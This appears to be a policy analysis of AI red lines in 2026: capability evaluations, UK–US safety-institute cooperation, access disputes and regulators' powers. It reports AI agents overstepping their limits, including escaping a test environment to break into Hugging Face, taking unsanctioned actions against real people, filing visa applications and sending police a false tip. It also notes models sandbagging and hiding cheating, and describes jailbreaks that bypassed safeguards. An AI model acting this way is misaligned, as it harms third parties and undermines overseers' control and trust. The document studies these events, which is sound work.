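On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. In tests on real software, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and at first gave only selected testers access to the strongest cyber abilities. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but when a company responds to its highest threshold by adding protection instead of stopping, safety depends heavily on those safeguards.

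### Biology and chemistry

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 systems. AISI found that by then models were outperforming PhD-level experts on open-ended tests in chemistry and biology. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

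A novice with such a plan may still be unable to carry it out. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the first randomised trial of whether models help novices in a real laboratory. It set tasks relevant to producing a virus for 153 people with minimal experience in biology. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four of those with a model completed the core tasks, compared with five of those who had only the internet.

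The trial is good evidence that the models did not make most novices as capable as virologists, but poor evidence about smaller effects. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with a model to six points better. A regulator that allowed at most five points of uplift could not have used the trial to clear the models.

The models were also from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given them incorrect advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so a new trial might come out differently, although better advice may still be of limited use to people who lack practical skill.

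A separate written test suggests that novices also don't get the full benefit of a model's ability. The test had 322 virology troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% on a selection of them, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% by themselves. The novices may have scored lower than the latest models partly because they used older ones, but testers who looked only at a model's own score would overestimate what a novice can get out of it.

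### Self-replication

The British institute tests self-replication by breaking it into smaller jobs, such as obtaining computing power or passing an identity check. Models succeeded at these increasingly often in controlled environments, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that there was no evidence of harmful or spontaneous behaviour of this kind. Both accounts describe the situation in late 2025, several model generations ago.

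A model that can usually do each step of a task may still fail to complete the whole task. If copying itself took a model five steps, and it had an 80% chance at each, it would complete all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). An agent that can retry failed steps would do better, so testers need to run the whole sequence, in an environment the copy cannot escape.

### The open-weight lag

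All this is more urgent because more than a few companies can build such models. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In The Last Ones, over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. The estimate covers only hacking, and the testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

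A red line that binds only closed developers would therefore delay the spread of a capability by months but not prevent it. If the lag had stayed the same, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. The institute warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match that particular jump. Such a line may well be worthwhile anyway, because defenders can use the time to fix their systems.

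A line that allows a capability "only behind safeguards" has a worse problem, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Some models may also have few safeguards to begin with. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this was effective for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. Nobody can recall a model after people have downloaded it, so testers would have to reach a verdict before the developer publishes the weights.

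### Which red lines have models crossed?

Some of the evidence comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the same month, AI agents at the British institute took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm.

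The table compares the evidence with the Beijing statement and the examples in the Global Call.

| Red line | Most relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses (Beijing) | Models complete simulated attacks alone, and Astra exploited new flaws in well-protected software | Probably crossed |
| Uncontrolled release of agents that outpace defenders (Global Call) | OpenAI restricts Astra's strongest abilities, but open-weight models are only months behind | Approached |
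| Help with weapons of mass destruction (both) | Novices write better plans with models, but a trial found no significant gain in the laboratory | Approached |
| Self-replication (both) | Models increasingly succeed at separate steps | Approached |
| Self-improvement without human assistance (Beijing) or authorisation (Global Call) | Testers have no agreed measure of how much human help is enough | Not testable as written |
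| Unduly increasing its own power (Beijing) | Agents under test took unauthorised actions against outside systems | Not testable as written |
| Consistently deceiving designers or regulators (Beijing) | Models can underperform on request and don't reliably admit to cheating | Not testable as written |
| Systems that people cannot shut down at once (Global Call) | The British institute stopped its agents within an hour of the alarm | No known breach |
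| AI control of nuclear launches, social scoring, weapons without human control (Global Call) | These depend on what governments do with a model | Not testable by evaluating a model |

The cyber verdict is the firmest. A model that can break into many well-protected systems without human guidance can presumably cause serious financial losses, even if nobody has let it try. The Hugging Face break-in hit a real company, which weakens the objections that OpenAI graded its own model and that the British simulations lacked defenders. On shutdown, the one-hour figure makes the testers' response look somewhat better than it was, because the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

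### Too late, or badly contained?

The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* reports that Yoshua Bengio called the Hugging Face break-in a "wake-up call" and urged governments and companies to prevent such cases instead of cleaning up afterwards. A United Nations scientific panel described the break-in as "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI. On this view, governments have waited too long to set red lines. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that this incident and several others happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A red line that applied only at release would not have prevented them.

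Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has "zero concerns" about the incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked, and the environments meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed.

The British institute's own account partly supports him. Its staff deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and they had no system designed to monitor the tests live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also exceeded their task in some runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The institute says it cannot be sure when the agents understood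 that they were acting in the real world.

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, also blames the developers, but she wants them to face mandatory testing, liability and enforceable conditions for release. The engineering explanation is therefore compatible with red lines, but they would forbid a company from using inadequate containment when it tests a model that can break out, rather than forbid the model itself. An inspector could check containment more easily than whether a model is "power-seeking". People still disagree about whether containment can keep up with more capable models. LeCun's argument explains past failures better than it supports confidence about future ones.

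Better training might help, but the evidence conflicts. OpenAI tested its models in simulations that included decoy targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be true because the set-ups differed, but a regulator would have to decide which one to rely on.

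After the incident, the British institute also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access and added live monitoring. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most testing. OpenAI had published Astra's system card four weeks earlier. If a red line had required the institute's full verdict before release, either Astra would have had to wait or another laboratory would have had to run the tests.

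## How have the British and American institutes worked together?

The British and American institutes have been formal partners since April 2024 and have tested several of the same models, sometimes before release. This makes the American institute the obvious choice to take over when the British one cannot finish its tests in time, though neither has to accept the other's findings.

### The 2024 memorandum

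Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*.

According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes planned to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges and share information. The two governments also planned to work with other countries on international standards for testing, developing and using frontier models.

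These aims were modest, and the partners said only that they "intend" to pursue them. Either institute could have tested a publicly accessible model without any agreement. They could share information only within the limits of national laws and their contracts, so a company that gave one institute confidential access might be able to keep the findings from the other. The British institute went further in its own announcement, writing that the two would also "share model access", which is not in the government's summary.

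Two weeks later, Donelan told Parliament that the institutes would work together on standards for developing frontier models as well as for testing them (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). A development standard could in principle contain a red line, but the summary of the memorandum includes no threshold, no procedure for a model that does badly in a test, and no consequence for a government that stops cooperating.

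### Two joint tests in 2024

The British institute got access to an unreleased model first. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it tested a near-final version and shared the results with the American institute. A forum post about the release, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argues that the testers probably had only shallow access, so users with more time might discover dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

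After signing its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, the American institute planned to work with the British one on feedback to both companies, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December.

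In their joint evaluations, the British and American institutes each ran their own tests and helped each other with methods and interpretation. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* each compare the new model with several earlier ones.

| New model | Test | Institute | New model's score | Best earlier model's score |
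|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges | American | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Sonnet | "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges | British | 36% | 29% |
| Upgraded Sonnet | Improving machine-learning models | American | 57% | 48% |
| Upgraded Sonnet | Software engineering | British | 66% | 64% |
| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges | American | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges | British | 36% or 46% | 46% |
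| o1 | Improving machine-learning models | American | 48% | 49% |
| o1 | Software engineering | British | 50% | 67% |

The machine-learning scores measure how much the new model improved other models, where 100% is the largest improvement humans had achieved. The other scores are success rates.

The institutes reached different results both times on whether the new model was better at hacking than the best earlier one. The upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse than the earlier model in the American tests but better in the British ones. With o1, the American tests showed an improvement and the British tests did not. The institutes warn that small differences may be within the margin of error. In the American test of Sonnet, the difference between 32.5% and 35% was one challenge out of 40.

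British scores also rose when the models had not changed. In the first joint test, no model solved more than 36% of the apprentice challenges. In the second, about six weeks later, one of those models scored 46%, presumably because the testers had changed their set-up or the number of attempts. If there had been a red line at 40%, this unchanged model, which was already on the market, would have crossed it.

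Even o1's score from the British institute is uncertain. NIST's summary gives 36%, but the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives 46%. The lower figure may be a copying mistake, since it matches Sonnet's score in the earlier test. The discrepancy hardly mattered in 2024, because nothing depended on the score.

Only the American institute published its biology results. Both models did about as well as earlier ones on multiple-choice questions about research tasks. When American staff gave the upgraded Sonnet access to bioinformatics software, it sometimes did better than human experts had. The British institute kept its findings private, which is understandable when the details might help someone make a weapon. But outsiders therefore cannot check whether the two institutes agreed in one of the areas where a red line would matter most.

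The institutes agreed most clearly about Sonnet's safeguards. American testers used publicly available jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. British testers added jailbreaks of their own and also got past them routinely. The institutes cautioned that developers have other protections, and that the two countries don't always agree on which requests are harmful. They did not publish a test of o1's safeguards.

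Both companies received findings before release, and neither is known to have delayed its model because of them. The public saw the Sonnet results four weeks after the release and the o1 results 13 days after. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the company's safety report, mentions that the institutes had tested the model but omits their findings.

The institutes did not test the models to decide whether they should go on sale. In their technical report on o1, they warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They tested an early version that lacked some of the final safeguards and often made mistakes when using software tools. Staff found ways around some of those mistakes, but thought a version better adapted to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

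### Safeguards and shared software

In 2025 both institutes helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Each tested several versions before Anthropic deployed them with models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the work produced key findings that helped the company strengthen its defences. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that OpenAI described its own voluntary work with the institutes on the same day in October 2025.

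This is the best evidence that the institutes' work has changed a product. It also shows why companies cooperate, since expert attackers tell them about weaknesses privately. A company has less reason to welcome testers who might stop a release.

The institutes share software too. The British institute developed Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and the American institute adapted its 40 hacking challenges to run on agents built with Inspect. Sharing a program makes it much easier for each institute to rerun the other's tests, though their scores may still differ if one chooses different tasks or allows more attempts.

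In September 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement that included further cooperation between the institutes. The United States suspended it that December in a trade dispute. The institutes still published another joint evaluation the following summer.

### A joint test of a Chinese model

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the two institutes published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), this time presenting a single set of results under both names.

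One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% for progress towards working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage with 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

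The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times through The Last Ones, a simulated attack. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack in one run. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The results were preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. But four days before the planned release of the weights, the institutes had published evidence that the model could carry out a simulated attack on its own and would try to when asked. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes had no common red line to compare the model with, and neither government has authority over a company in Beijing.

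The assessment was close to the 2024 memorandum's plan for a joint test of a publicly available model. Such tests are relatively easy to arrange because neither institute needs early access from an American company or has to protect the company's secrets.

### The international network

Both institutes also belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments agreed to launch at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

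By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its name no longer included the word "safety", and neither did those of the British and American institutes. Britain coordinates the network, which gives it some influence over the agenda but no authority over the other members.

In July 2025 members published a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which was meant to improve testing methods. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. A year later they met in Seoul to continue work on best practice and discuss open questions about measurement.

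The network does not appear to have agreed on a threshold. Its members could agree on how many attempts a model should get at a task even if their governments disagreed about what score would be too high. Agreement on methods would still be useful, as the two sets of British hacking scores from 2024 show.

### The dispute over access

The institutes' cooperation depends partly on whether American companies may show their models to British testers. In early June 2026 the White House published an executive order that envisaged companies voluntarily showing certain models to the US government before any other "trusted partner" saw them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that a classified threshold would determine which models this covered.

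Ten days later the US government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the British institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September for a set of American organisations only, and did not give it to the British institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays a Financial Times report. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой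 ИИ-модели*, which draws on the same report.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. He added that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

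On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico relied on two unnamed sources, one a senior US official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

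The US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. "Because they're American companies," the official explained, adding that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Wanting time to fix weaknesses is reasonable when a model can find unpatched flaws. But only weeks earlier, the British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either American testers had already finished with that model, or the government had applied the policy less consistently than the official said.

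Reports also differ on how the request related to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the request a ban and treats it as the reason Anthropic withheld the model. That is plausible, since Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. But Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and, according to Bloomberg, gave the British institute no explanation.

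The British government neither confirmed nor denied the reported request that companies withhold models from its institute. It said the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and with leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. This was its usual practice. When asked in January which companies had given the institute early access, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

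### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind after Narayan lobbied for access. Rozen wrote for Reuters that American developers could again give the British institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

In a speech in London the next day, Narayan announced that Britain had been working with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, NDTV Profit reported. He credited a recent summit with King Charles for helping ministers and technology executives to reach the breakthrough. By using the word "retain", he avoided saying that the institute had lost access, and ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

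Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express. But the press had named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, as the companies that received the White House's request, so his example did not show that the institute had regained access to those two companies' newest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute got its access back after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The loss of access may have lasted longer, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing 40 days before the reported reversal. It is not clear when the White House first made its request.

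When asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. The reversal reportedly allows American companies to cooperate but does not require them to.

### Since October

The best evidence that access has returned comes from OpenAI, which says the British institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale. The Straits Times reported that the institute called them "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought the model could probably do more than the tests had shown.

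Britain has also strengthened ties with other countries' institutes. In May 2026 the British institute agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings. On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments commit to working on compatible security standards and holding regular exchanges about frontier models. They also plan to share sensitive reports through Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership that includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

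The Canadian agreement is more specific than the 2024 memorandum about how to pass on sensitive information. It is equally tentative about staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which the two governments are only "exploring", and the announcement contains no threshold. Canada and Australia cannot make up for lost access to unreleased American models, although their institutes could help run tests once Britain has a model.

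Reports of the reversal mention no change to the June executive order, so the US government may still expect to see the most capable models first. British testers would then have less time before a release, and a joint red line would be hard to apply if one institute started testing weeks after the other. The order does contain an official threshold, and the two institutes have never had a common one. But the threshold is American and classified, and it is meant to decide which models the US government sees first, not which ones are too dangerous to build.

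## What power do the institutes have over AI developers?

Neither institute can forbid a company to build or release a model. If British or American testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, they could warn the company and their own government, but someone else would have to stop the release. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could force a company to withdraw a model, and its testers seem to have had little say in the decision.

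### Testing by consent

The British institute is a government directorate, now in the Cabinet Office, and it tests unreleased models by voluntary agreement with their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that it has no direct regulatory powers but considerable influence. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI and Anthropic credited it with finding several weaknesses in models they released in mid-2026. A warning from the institute would probably reach the prime minister quickly, but developers don't need a British licence to release a model, so the government couldn't respond by revoking one.

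The American institute belongs to NIST, a standards agency. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the frontier AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. ExecutiveGov reported that even the institute's October 2026 practices for incidents with AI agents only recommend that companies confirm containment before the agents resume work and that they notify the government.

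### The American institute in 2026

An institute that cannot give orders depends on its reputation, its access to senior officials and its freedom to publish. The American institute had trouble with all three in 2026.

In April, the White House removed the US institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since.

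In May, the department removed a section of its website about the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, the administration stopped the institute from publishing its model assessments. The joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July, but by August members of Congress were asking about the missing reports. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

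The same article, citing two unnamed former officials, reports that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the institute might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Reporting to the White House might make it easier for the institute to get a dangerous model stopped, but harder to publish findings that the president disliked.

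### The June shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for cyberdefence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

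*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes what followed as a 24-hour scramble. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

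Anthropic disputes that the discovery was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But it also complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders have little from the government to compare with Anthropic's account.

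The American institute had tested the model days before the shutdown, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a struggle among officials, advisers and business leaders whom the president listened to. During the shutdown, the institute tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The institute could therefore have examined Amazon's claim before anyone acted on it, but no procedure required officials to wait for its opinion.

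The legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. The government relied on a 2018 law and on rules that treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. But when a foreigner prompts a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

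Even if the courts accept it, an export control is a poor way to enforce a red line. It is fast, but the directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide only because the company couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company with good identity checks could have kept selling the models to Americans. The directive also did nothing to stop Anthropic from training a more capable model.

The government doesn't always need a formal order. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has good reason to agree.

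### Rules that companies can decline

Ten days before the shutdown, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up the early-access arrangement that later complicated British testing. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The threshold depends only on how capable a model is at cyberattacks, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments, which design the tests and the framework, must consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director, but the order doesn't name the American institute.

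The order also provides that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The Commerce Department nevertheless demanded a licence under a different law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date.

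On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

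The promise to monitor training is useful because agents have escaped during tests well before release. But the accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop. It also provides no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. His administration has not explained how it will check whether companies keep their promises.

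That task may fall to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the government's personnel office. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its members have powers in their other jobs. For example, the FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might be able to act against a signatory that advertised its audits but never carried them out.

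After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, the Force said that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm. It called this a national security duty and not optional, but named no penalty, according to both UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* and RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said on 17 October that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that the existing demand is not legally binding. The Force has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make its recommendations.

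Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims itself. Outside auditors would report to company boards, while officials could check compliance and pursue enforcement. But he opposes a broad slowdown because he thinks other countries would continue, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### Laws that could carry a threshold

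Biometric Update notes that developers already have binding duties under EU and California law. New York and Illinois will add their own on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers could attach a shared red line to several of these duties.

| Law | Relevant duty | How a red line could fit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most powerful general-purpose models and reduce their risks | The European Commission can already ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and could use the line to decide when |
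| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | A common capability threshold could replace the ones that companies choose for themselves |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Crossing the line could count as an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | Auditors could check models against the line |

The European Commission and state authorities enforce these laws, so the two institutes could supply the measurements but not the penalties.

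### Bills to give the institutes legal force

The American bill that has made the most progress would protect the institute by writing it into law, but would not give it power over companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June 2026. It would also rename the institute again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill unanimously a week later. AIP's tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action by mid-November. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

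Obernolte's replacement text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), explicitly gives the director no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. The committee adopted it with some amendments. Testing would remain voluntary for companies. The director would gain a seat in White House discussions of AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The institute could also share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except in countries the US classes as foreign adversaries. This would give its partnership with the British institute a legal basis.

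A statute would make the institute harder to abolish, but it would not have prevented most of its troubles in 2026. Publishing evaluations would remain optional, and nothing in the text would stop the government from dismissing a director after four days.

The Great American AI Act would go further. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 4 June. It would move the institute out of NIST and have it license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but not follow its recommendations, according to Transformer. The draft also includes reporting duties and possible civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026). It would override some state AI laws, and opposition to that part has left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. By late July, its sponsors had introduced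 the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Another bill would create a power to hold back models, but would give it to the NSA. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. Developers would have to submit covered models for a 30-day review, with a possible 30-day extension. They could generally deploy a model only after implementing the agency's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model, so a pause in testing like the British institute's in 2026 could let a dangerous model through. The bill is with two House committees.

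Rasser proposes creating an agency by statute to review models for security risks. It would have emergency powers better suited to the job than export controls, and would work towards recognising allies' reviews. He expects critics to object that industry or politicians would capture the agency, but he thinks such capture already happened in June, when one company's unverified claim about a competitor's product led to a worldwide shutdown.

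The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning the institutes into regulators. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 FLOP, data centres would need one if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and businesses would need one to build applications on a licensed model. The regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal cases.

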